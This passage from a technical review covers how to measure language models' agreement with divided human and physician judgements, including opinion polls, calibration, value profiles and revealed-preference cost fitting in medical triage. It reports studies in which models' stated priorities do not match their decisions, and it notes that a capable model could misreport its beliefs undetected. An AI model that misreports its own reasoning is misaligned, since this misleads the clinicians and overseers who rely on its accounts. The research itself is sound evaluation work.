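| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.05 |

If a model recommends the operation with probability q, its agreement with a random physician is 0.45 + 0.10q, which is highest when q is 1. A developer who maximises agreement will therefore get a model that never gives the minority's answer, however narrow the majority. A good distributional score can also be misleading, because the coin is only 0.05 away from the physicians but contains no medical knowledge. Neither problem arises when the target is a single clinician, as in the Alignment Compliance Index, because each case has only one recorded answer.

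### Comparing a model with an opinion poll

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models with the American public. Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so they could find a model's spread of answers without asking each question many times. They took the probabilities of the answer letters (A, B, C and so on) and rescaled them to add up to 1.

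Poll answers often form a scale, which total variation distance ignores. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always answers "not at all", but the total variation distance is 1 for both. OpinionQA therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one spread into the other, where moving every answer by one option counts as 1. With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so

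alignment = average over questions of [1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)]

With four options, the model that answers "a fair amount" scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and the other scores 0. A model's representativeness is its alignment with the answers of the whole population. Researchers still use this score. *Mind the Gap* (2026), for example, applies it and two other distances to public opinion in Asia.

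The nine models are outdated, but the results show how the score behaves. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the overall population than any model was. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, usually put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. It tended to match the most common answer among liberals and moderates but missed the disagreement within those groups. Asking models to answer as a member of a particular group helped only modestly. OpenAI's ada, an early and much smaller model that was not trained on human feedback, scored highest with every political and income group.

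### High scores from evenly spread answers

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) showed in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* that a very weak model can score well if its answers are close to random. They gave 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey on matters such as sex, income and health insurance. All the models had a substantial bias linked to the label "A". When the researchers averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options, models without further training spread their answers almost evenly, whatever the question. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to people's, but even they were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

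A model that spreads its answers evenly gets a high alignment score with any group that is itself divided. Suppose that on a question with four ordered options, one group splits 30%, 30%, 25% and 15%, and another splits 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%. A model that gives each option 25% has an alignment of 0.92 with the first group and 0.64 with the second. It seems to represent the first group much better, although it has no information about either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the OpinionQA polls. Models without further training had seemed to represent people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics best, and these groups had the most evenly spread answers in their categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models had seemed to represent badly, had the least evenly spread answers. For most of these models, the score mainly reflects how evenly a group's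 answers are spread.

Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in different orders and found their results held. That check deals with the bias towards "A" but not with this problem, and may make it worse. A model that always picks the first option will pick every answer equally often once the order is shuffled, so its answers will look like those of a divided population.

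The problem persists in newer models. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their survey answers matched those of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model. Mongolia came second, level with the United States and other Western countries, although the model had been trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers to these questions are spread almost evenly. A simple safeguard is to report the score that evenly spread answers would get alongside the model's score, as studies of kappa report chance agreement.

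### Stated percentages and actual answers

Liu and colleagues got the Mongolian result by asking the model to write down percentages for the options, which usually gives better scores than using its letter probabilities. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ways of getting a spread of answers from a model that is simulating a demographic group. GPT-4's average total variation distance from the group was 0.229 when it wrote down percentages, 0.278 when it wrote a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and 0.550 when the researchers used its letter probabilities. An even spread would have scored 0.363. Models' letter probabilities also failed to match a biased coin, even when the prompt stated how often it came up heads, while their written percentages were much closer.

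Written percentages show what a model can report about a group, while letter probabilities determine which answer it gives when asked to choose. Liu and colleagues found that the most likely answer differed between the two methods for 37% of questions, averaged over three models. A company that tests a model by its written percentages and then uses it to simulate individual customers could therefore get a good score but inaccurate simulations.

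Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two spreads, with just enough weight on the letter probabilities to keep the model's top answer. Across six models, the share of questions on which the top answer matched rose from 71.6% to 95.6%, while the distance from people's answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The average describes the model better but doesn't change it, so someone who runs the model in the usual way will still get answers from the letter probabilities, which in their tests were far more concentrated than people's answers.

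### Order, wording and format

Even with a fixed method, small changes to a question can change the score. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international surveys. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A change in format alone could thus move a model from one country's typical answer to another's.

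Less direct tests had similar problems. When the same models compared job applicants' cover letters, their apparent cultural preferences depended on whether the prompt cast them as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. Results also depended on whether the format allowed a neutral answer. An earlier study had concluded that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues again found unequal preferences on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but when they added a midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. The first result may still be meaningful, since a model that has to allocate a scarce resource may have no neutral option. But the forced choices alone could not show that GPT-4o would express no preference whenever the format allowed it.

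Later studies found the same sensitivity to order. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the scale moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers trained models on different mixtures of opinions and measured how their agreement with survey statements changed. Reversing the options usually reversed the direction of the change.

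A researcher who used only one order could therefore have reported that the training made a model more favourable to a view when the other order suggested the opposite. Averaging over both orders removes this bias but also pulls the answers towards an even spread, so a study needs to report the results for each order and the average.

### Calibration when people disagree

The usual test of calibration also fails when respondents disagree. Suppose physicians split 55 to 45 on each of 100 questions, and a model accurately assigns 55% to the majority answer each time. If the majority answer counts as correct, the model is right on all 100 questions but only 55% confident, so its calibration error is 0.45. To get a perfect score, it would have to assign 100% to the majority answer, even though only 55% of physicians chose it.

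Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, tested this on a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. They compared RoBERTa, a small language model, with an "oracle" that output the percentage of people who chose each answer. They also tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

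| | Accuracy against the majority | Expected calibration error | Average distance from people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |

The oracle is the worst of the three by the usual measure. Temperature scaling seems to solve RoBERTa's problem almost completely, but it hardly brings the model closer to what people said. It reduced both the number of very large errors and the number of questions on which RoBERTa had matched people almost exactly.

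Baan and colleagues recommend calculating the total variation distance on each question and looking at how the errors are distributed. They also compare the model's uncertainty with people's and check whether both rank the answers in the same order. Scoring the stated probability against one randomly chosen person's answer, instead of the majority's, would remove the absurd result for the oracle, but errors on different questions could still cancel out. Suppose 90% of physicians recommend treatment in one case and 20% in another. A model that states 55% for both is right on average but off by 35 percentage points in each case.

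The comparison requires many answers per question. With only 25 physicians, a true split of 55 to 45 has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so a perfect model would appear to be off by about 8 points on average. Baan and colleagues dealt with this by drawing 20 of the 100 human answers at random and measuring how far they were from the full set, which gives a realistic standard for a good model. RoBERTa fell far short of that standard. They also warn that annotators' careless errors can look like real disagreement.

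### ValuePrism: 50 dilemmas and 25 physicians

Chandak and colleagues brought these questions to medicine with ValuePrism, a set of 50 dilemmas in which both options are medically reasonable. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain. She may survive, probably with serious disability. Her parents want treatment to continue, several clinicians think it has become disproportionate, and the law allows either course. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed and edited almost half of the rest.

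Twenty-five US physicians answered each case once, and 12 models answered each case ten times. The physicians disagreed a great deal. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.244, and in 24 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Entropy measures the division within each case, from 0 when all the answers are the same to 1 when they split evenly. The physicians' median was 0.855, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7.

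For 11 of the 12 models, the median entropy was zero, so each gave the same answer all ten times in at least half the cases. The models did not become less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most. The correlation between a model's entropy and the physicians' averaged −0.005 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, though entropies that are mostly zero leave little variation to correlate. The models were responding to the content of the cases, since rewording them changed few decisions, but reversing the ethically important details, such as which treatment the patient wanted, changed 23%.

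This consistency is less clearly a fault. A model's ten answers are most like one physician's answers on ten different days, but each physician answered only once and might have been just as consistent if asked again. The results show that one model cannot stand in for a panel, but not that it is more rigid than a single physician.

### From decisions to value profiles

Chandak and colleagues also tried to infer which values lay behind the decisions, using four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Each option has a tag for each value: +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it is neutral. The value-difference vector Δ is the first option's tags minus the second's.

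In one case, the choice is between holding a psychiatric patient against their will and discharging them. The hold promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence and violates autonomy and justice. Suppose that discharge promotes autonomy and is neutral on the rest. Then Δ is −2 for autonomy, +1 for beneficence, +1 for nonmaleficence and −1 for justice. The researchers fit a weight w for each value so that

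ln(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

where p is the share of answers choosing the first option. With weights of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, in the same order, the right side is −1.0 + 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.5, so p is 38%. A further formula turns the weights into shares that add up to 100%:

share of value v = exp(w_v / 0.262) / (sum of the same term over all four values)

The researchers chose the constant 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of simulated decision-makers. In the example, the shares are 45%, 31%, 14% and 10%, close to the physician panel's profile.

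| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Distance from the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% | 0.128 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 0.176 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.0% | 68.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% | 0.141 |

The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical profiles and at most 1. Chandak and colleagues calculated the same distance between each physician and a pool of the others, and counted a model as within the physicians' range if its distance was below 0.147, the 95th percentile of the physicians' distances. Eight of the 12 models were within the range, all except GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol, which they tested later, was just inside the limit.

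All 12 models gave autonomy a smaller share than the pooled physicians did, and six gave it a smaller share than any of the 25 individual physicians. A hospital that read only the distances would miss this tendency, because a distance does not show the direction of a difference.

The finding that most language models fall within the physicians' range also depends on the method. Each physician's profile comes from only 50 answers, and the resulting noise widens the range. Chandak and colleagues tried a second statistical model that reduces this noise by pulling individual estimates towards the group average. Under it, eight of the 12 language models each had at least an 88% probability of lying outside the range.

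The profiles leave much of each decision unexplained. GPT-5.2's shares of 67.6% and 6.1% imply that its weight for beneficence exceeds its weight for autonomy by only 0.262 × ln(67.6/6.1) = 0.63. If one option promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, the other does the reverse, and the remaining values are balanced, the formula predicts that GPT-5.2 will choose the first option 78% of the time. But GPT-5.2 usually gives the same answer in all ten runs of a case. Other features of the cases, or interactions between the values, must also affect its decisions.

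The tags are another source of uncertainty. When eight physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of tags. Most disagreements were about whether an option affected a value, rather than whether it promoted or violated that value. With the new tags, the top value stayed the same for six of the 12 models, and the full order of the four values stayed the same for only two. The ranking of models by distance from the physicians was more stable. The finding that GPT-5.2 was far from this panel is therefore more reliable than the finding that it puts beneficence first.

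The panel was a small group of unpaid volunteers, mainly from academic medical centres, so it may not represent American physicians. Nobody could ask the patient a question, consult a colleague or propose a third option, as a doctor usually would. GPT-5.2 was one of the models tested and had also written drafts, though physicians had revised many of them.

### A spread of answers, a steerable model or a single answer

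*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways for a model to serve people who disagree. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. A steerable model answers from a specified perspective. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable, presents all the reasonable answers together.

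Reproducing the population's spread of answers is right for simulation, since a polling company testing a questionnaire needs the minority's answers as well as the majority's. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotator disagreement, reports that language models' judgements still show less disagreement than the annotators' do. For medical advice, the argument for reproducing the spread is that one model may advise many patients. If every patient considering the risky operation consulted one model that always recommended it, none would hear the view of the 45% of physicians who disagree. Chandak and colleagues point out that patients can now hear other views by changing doctors or seeking a second opinion. The 12 models had value profiles about as varied as the physicians', but a patient usually consults only one model.

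The case against is that patients would receive advice at random. Two patients with the same illness and the same wishes could get opposite recommendations, and the model could give no reason for the difference. Physicians differ because each weighs the considerations in a particular way, not because they choose at random. Sorensen and colleagues add that a model of this kind would express harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and that someone must first decide whose distribution of opinions it should match. American physicians, Indian physicians and patients might all split differently. Disagreement can also come from error. If 45% of physicians miscalculated a dose, a model that made the same mistake 45% of the time would not benefit any patient.

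A steerable model avoids the lottery by tying the answer to the person it concerns. A patient could get advice that reflects whether they value independence above a longer life or the reverse. Researchers can score such a model by calculating its agreement rate separately for each perspective. But someone has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as a nationality can produce stereotypes. Prompting is also an unreliable way to steer. When Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from particular countries, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from one another. Optimised prompts reduced the ratio to 1.9. Chandak and colleagues have not yet tested whether instructions can change a model's value profile.

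Steering may also be superficial. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of organisations with different decision policies, found that in one domain models reached similar accuracy although they differed greatly in how well they followed the organisation's process. Agreement with an expert consensus can be superficial too. Chandak and colleagues, studying blood-sugar control, found that newer models' rankings of patients correlated more strongly with an index based on clinicians' preferences than older models' rankings did. But when the researchers varied the patients' readings, some models weighed mildly low and mildly high blood sugar differently from the index.

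The argument for a single answer is strongest where people share a resource. If two hospitals use the same model to allocate intensive-care beds, identical patients should have the same chance of a bed, and the public should be able to examine and challenge one stated rule. The rule does not have to follow the majority, since a majority of 55% is weak evidence that the other 45% are wrong. Whether the rule is defensible depends on the reasons for it and the authority of whoever adopted it, and an agreement rate doesn't measure either.

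For advice to one patient, a combination seems better than any of these alone. The model can set out the reasonable options, connect them to what the patient cares about, and then make a recommendation if the patient wants one. Current models already do part of this. In ValuePrism, their explanations mentioned on average 86% of the relevant values, counting both options equally, before recommending one. A model could also tell the patient how divided physicians are. This requires good distributional agreement in its written percentages but no randomness in its advice. Those percentages would have to be more accurate than the ones Meister and colleagues measured in 2024. With GPT-4's average error of 0.23, a patient might hear that physicians split 55 to 45 when the true split was 78 to 22.

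## Revealed preferences: separating beliefs from costs

Two physicians may disagree about a risky operation because one thinks it is more likely to fail. They may also agree on the odds but disagree about how much worse a failed operation is than an untreated illness. An agreement rate compares only choices, so a model can match a physician while using different probabilities, different priorities or both. Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for the costs or values that best explain a set of choices. For example, Chandak and colleagues fitted value weights to clinical dilemmas, though their method did not measure beliefs. Other researchers now ask language models for probabilities as well as choices, to separate beliefs from values.

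### From a probability to a diagnosis

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to diagnose a disease that a patient has with probability p. Diagnosing a healthy patient is a false positive and costs c_FP. Missing the disease is a false negative and costs c_FN. A diagnosis is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · c_FP. The expected cost of not diagnosing is p · c_FN. Diagnosing is the cheaper option when (1 − p) · c_FP is less than p · c_FN, which rearranges to

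p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5.

Suppose two models with these thresholds evaluate the same 100 patients and agree on each patient's probability. Thirty patients are above 0.5, ten are between 0.2 and 0.5, and 60 are below 0.2. The model with the 0.2 threshold diagnoses 40 patients, and the model with the 0.5 threshold diagnoses 30. They agree on 90% of patients, with a kappa of 0.78, despite a fourfold difference in how they weigh a missed case against a false alarm. At a clinic that sees mainly doubtful cases, the same two models could disagree about most patients.

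The same choice can also come from different beliefs. A model that puts the probability at 0.3 and has a threshold of 0.2 will diagnose, and so will a model that puts it at 0.6 and has a threshold of 0.5. If the hospital then tells both models to treat the two errors as equally bad, the first model will stop diagnosing and the second will continue to. A model that misjudges probabilities needs better medical knowledge or more information about the patient, while a model with the wrong threshold needs different instructions or training.

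### Fitting costs to choices

Once we know the probability a model assigns to a disease, each choice it makes narrows the range of cost ratios that could explain its behavior. A model that diagnoses a patient when it assigns a probability of 0.3 acts as though a missed case costs at least 0.7/0.3 = 2.3 times as much as a false alarm. If it does not diagnose another patient at a probability of 0.15, the ratio is at most 0.85/0.15 = 5.7. With a perfectly consistent model, a few dozen choices would be enough to find the ratio quite precisely.

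Real models are less consistent, so *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical version of this reasoning. The researchers gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of the disease. In a separate query with the same details, they asked whether the model could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. If it said it could not, they counted this as a deferral, which has its own cost, c_D. With c_FP = 1, c_FN = 4 and c_D = 0.5, a perfectly consistent decision-maker would diagnose the disease above a probability of 0.5, rule it out below 0.125 and defer in between.

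To allow for inconsistency, they used the logit model, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula for reward models:

P(action) = exp(−expected cost of the action) / (sum of the same term over all three actions)

Suppose the costs are 5 for a false positive, 20 for a false negative and 2.5 for deferring. At p = 0.3, the expected costs are 3.5 for diagnosing, 6 for ruling the disease out and 2.5 for deferring, so the formula gives probabilities of 26%, 2% and 72%. Doubling all three costs would raise the probability of deferring to 88% without changing their ratios. The researchers searched for the costs that made the model's recorded choices most probable, so the overall size of the costs reflects how consistent those choices are. Only the ratios, c_FN/c_FP and c_D/c_FP, can be read as priorities.

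The cases came from four medical tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants. The heart and diabetes cases were based on patient and survey records, and the other two on probability models written by a clinician. The researchers tested three models that are now old, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and counted GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning as two models.

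### Stated costs and fitted costs

Yamin and colleagues also asked each model directly for the relative costs of the three outcomes, once for the task in general and again for individual patients. They worked out which action had the lowest expected cost in each case, given the model's stated probability, and counted how often the model had chosen that action.

| | Costs stated for the task | Costs stated for each patient | Costs fitted to the choices |
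|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The costs that models stated for the task predicted between 24% and 58% of their decisions, while the fitted costs predicted 61% to 82%. The stated costs usually gave more weight to missed cases, relative to false alarms, than the models' choices implied. A hospital that asked a model about its priorities and relied on the answer would have been misled in most of these tests. Llama is a partial exception, because the costs it stated for individual patients predicted its decisions almost as well as the fitted ones.

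The prompts may explain part of the gap. They asked what the relative costs "should be", which invites a recommendation rather than a description of the model's own behaviour. The decision prompt asked whether the patient was "likely" to have the condition. The literal answer is yes whenever the probability is above 50%, whatever the costs. A model that read the question this way would appear to weigh both errors equally, even if it would send a patient for treatment at a much lower probability.

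A gap between stated priorities and behaviour also appears outside medicine. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked four models which of ten values, such as security or achievement, they would encourage when advising someone with a given problem. The models then wrote the advice, and a model judge labelled the values in it. The match between the stated values and those in the advice scored between 0.44 and 0.48, where random labels score about 0.30 and a perfect match scores 1. Reasoning step by step before writing lowered the score for three of the four models. Some of the mismatch must come from the judge, which agreed only imperfectly with human annotators (kappa of about 0.62).

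### Telling a model which costs to use

If a model's default priorities are wrong for a hospital, the simplest remedy is to state the right ones in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues did this with several sets of costs and refitted the ratios to the new decisions. They measured progress on a logarithmic scale, so a model that moves from a ratio of 1 to 2 when asked for 4 has gone halfway. The ratios usually moved in the requested direction, but often stopped short or went too far. GPT-5 with high reasoning landed near the target most often, but its ratio still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. That rose to 25% with minimal reasoning, and was higher still for DeepSeek.

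They then tested whether the fitted costs could predict how much such an instruction would help. They simulated a decision-maker with the model's stated probabilities and fitted costs, and added up the cost of its errors using the requested costs. They then repeated the simulation with a decision-maker that used the requested costs. If the total fell from 50 to 40, for example, the predicted gain would be 20%. The correlation between the predicted gains and those the models actually achieved was 0.56, so the predictions accounted for about a third of the variation.

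The correlation rose to 0.91 when the simulation used costs fitted to the decisions made after the instruction. This figure can only be calculated after the model has been steered, so it is not a forecast, and a simulation fitted to a set of decisions will tend to produce errors like those in the decisions. Still, the result suggests that many of the forecasts missed because the models behaved much like a decision-maker who kept the same beliefs but adopted the requested costs imperfectly.

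Newer models follow such instructions better, though not equally well. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to emergency triage with six models, each at three levels of reasoning. The models were told, for example, that a missed emergency cost 10 and an unnecessary visit 1, which implies a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.09. GPT-5.4 followed the requested ratios closely over most of the range, even with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek's V4 models did so with reasoning on. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at extreme ratios. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed their decisions with reasoning off. Without any instruction, the models put moderate to strong weight on missed emergencies, depending on the model and the level of reasoning.

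### Knowledge and priorities in ChatGPT Health

The triage cases came from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), in which ChatGPT Health underrated about half of true emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within one or two days. Yamin and colleagues argue that much of what looks like a lack of medical knowledge here was a matter of priorities.

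GPT-5-mini, the model on which the product reportedly ran, and three larger models each estimated the probability that each patient needed emergency care. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, these models gave the emergency the higher probability at least 95% of the time. The product caught only 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of other patients to hospital unnecessarily, as one would expect from a system with a high threshold. Instructing GPT-5-mini to weight missed emergencies five or ten times as heavily raised the share it caught by roughly 50%.

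Priorities cannot be the whole explanation. The instruction did not increase unnecessary referrals, whereas lowering a threshold normally causes some extra false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate as the product, GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have identified more emergencies. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this shortfall and suggest that the product may not have applied one consistent set of costs. They could not test the product itself because that version is no longer available.

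The 64 emergencies in the main analysis are variants of only four distinct emergencies, each appearing in 16 versions that differ in details such as the patient's race and sex. A model that missed two of the four in every variant would therefore score 50%. The wider analysis, which counts doubtful cases as emergencies, has 640 variants and shows a similar but weaker pattern.

All of these models ranked patients well, but most were poorly calibrated. If 30% of the patients to whom a model assigns a 10% risk need emergency care, a threshold of 0.2 on its stated probabilities will miss many patients who need it. Yamin and colleagues therefore suggest that a hospital review a modest sample of its own cases and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost on that sample. This works as long as the model ranks patients well and the relation between stated and actual risk stays stable.

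### Whether the stated probability is the one in use

The method assumes that a model bases its choices on the probability it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) presents a test of this assumption that doesn't require knowing the model's costs. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a disease, and diagnoses 20 of them with it. If the 30% reflects everything the model has learned from their records, those 20 should be no more likely to have the disease than the other 80. If 12 of the 20 have it but only 18 of the 80 do, the model's choices contain information that its stated probability leaves out.

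The researchers ran this test with the same four models and four tasks, using 200 cases per task. In all 16 combinations, the model's choices carried information about the true diagnosis beyond its stated probability, though usually only a modest amount. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% to 6% on average for DeepSeek and both versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama. A further test checked whether choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Choices clearly did so in nine combinations, and only Llama on the fever cases clearly failed. Passing both tests would not prove that a model uses the probability it states, since a sufficiently capable model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

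Random errors in the stated probabilities have little effect on the fitted costs. When Yamin and colleagues added noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical cost ratio changed by no more than 2.5%. A consistent error is more serious, and more data would not correct it. Suppose a model acts as though a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, so it diagnoses when the odds of disease exceed 1 to 4. If it always states odds twice as high as those it acts on, it will seem to start diagnosing at 1 to 2, and the fitted ratio will be 2 instead of 4.

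Beliefs and costs are also harder to change separately than the theory suggests. In one experiment, Yamin and colleagues included the true probability in the prompt, which should have improved the models' beliefs without changing their costs. Gains predicted on that basis had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual gains. When the researchers refitted the costs to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. Given a probability, the models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The fitted costs changed even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate, which should have added no information. A ratio fitted under one prompt may therefore not describe the same model under another.

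Changing the payoffs can also shift a model's stated probabilities. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on 20 subjects, including medicine, finance and education. When the prompt mentioned payoffs, the models' stated probabilities moved by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain, even with the same evidence. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same response. Training each model to keep its original probability and choose the action with the better expected payoff reduced both problems. After training, the models chose that action about as reliably on new subjects as on familiar ones, but less reliably when the prompt described the payoffs in an unfamiliar way. Unfamiliar descriptions hardly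 affected the stated probabilities, but these shifted two to three times as much on new subjects as on familiar ones.

The same researchers removed one or both costs from half of the prompts, so those prompts had no right answer about what to do. Before training, models answering directly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, they did so in at least 85%. Most tests of diagnosis or triage also leave out the costs, so scoring a model's decisions against a clinician's also scores the model on costs missing from the prompt.

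### High consistency from constant deferral

The percentages that compare stated with fitted costs are also agreement rates, here with a simulated decision-maker that uses the model's own stated probabilities. They have the same weakness as other agreement rates when one answer dominates. On the diabetes cases, the fitted costs matched 98.6% of the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while the costs it stated matched none, probably because the model deferred almost every time. A deferral cost near zero reproduces such decisions perfectly, but it gives almost no information about how the model weighs a missed case against a false alarm, because the model hardly ever risked either error.

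Yamin and colleagues report that models deferred almost constantly in several settings. Before taking 82% as a sign of coherent priorities, a reader would need to see a kappa or know how often the rule "always choose the model's most common action" matches the decisions. The fitted costs also have an advantage over the stated ones because they were scored on the decisions used to fit them. This probably explains little of the gap, since only three numbers were fitted to a couple of hundred choices, but fitting the costs on half the cases and predicting the other half would settle the question. In the later triage study, the models had no option to defer, and they matched their fitted rules in roughly 80% to 100% of decisions.

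Even costs that fit a model's choices well in one task may not predict its choices in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated the weight models gave to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Estimates from 15 standard economic tests did not consistently predict the models' choices in three games about shared resources and common funds, but estimates from one game did help predict choices in the others. Along with preferences, the paper fitted decision-making habits, such as looking only one round ahead. Without that step, a model that depletes a shared resource because it fails to plan would look selfish.

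Some choices do not reflect preferences over outcomes. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models often gave different weights to two identical investment portfolios when the labels or positions changed. A method that fits preferences to such choices will still produce estimates, so it first needs a check for label and position effects.

### The direction of disagreement on aneurysms

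A study that collects no probabilities can still report something about costs by counting each kind of error separately. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the records of 67 patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may bleed. Surgery can prevent a bleed but can also cause serious harm. A hospital team had advised observation for 49 of the patients and treatment for 18. The models agreed with the team on 72% to 80% of cases across several ways of presenting them, with kappas between 0.34 and 0.51.

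The table shows the results for the standard clinical description. The error counts follow from the published totals and agreement rates. The last two columns give the total cost of the disagreements, treating the team's advice as correct and weighting one kind of error four times as heavily as the other. The bottom row shows the results of observing everyone.

| | Agreement | Treatment against the team's advice | Observation against the team's advice | Total if missed treatment costs 4 | Total if unneeded treatment costs 4 |
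|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4 | 74.6% | 14 | 3 | 26 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.1% | 16 | 2 | 24 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.6% | 12 | 7 | 40 | 55 |
| Observe everyone | 73.1% | 0 | 18 | 72 | 18 |

The three models differ by only two cases in overall agreement, but their ranking depends on which error is worse. Gemini does best and Claude worst if failing to treat is the worse error. The ranking reverses if unneeded treatment is worse, and all three models then do much worse than a rule that never treats anyone, even though that rule has the same agreement rate as Gemini.

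ChatGPT and Gemini leaned significantly towards treatment. Claude's disagreements leaned the same way, 12 to 7, but a split that uneven could easily arise by chance. This does not show why a model recommends treatment too often. The model may overestimate the risk of a bleed, or it may give a bleed more weight than the team does. Asking the models for the probabilities of a bleed and of a surgical complication would have helped to separate these explanations.

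Narayan and colleagues also rewrote the cases as if the patient were asking. With the same facts in the patient's voice, Gemini withdrew a recommendation to treat in seven cases and added one in none, and its lean towards treatment was no longer significant. ChatGPT's lean persisted in every version. When the patient expressed anxiety about treatment, Claude stopped recommending treatment in ten cases and gave no clear recommendation instead. The researchers excluded such answers from the agreement calculation, so Claude's 77.8% agreement in that version covers only 54 of the 67 patients.

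They treat shifts away from the team's advice as harmful. The change of voice seems to give no good reason for a different recommendation. Anxiety is less clear, because a patient who dreads surgery may reasonably weigh its harms more heavily than the team did. A model that adopted the patient's costs would agree less with the team.

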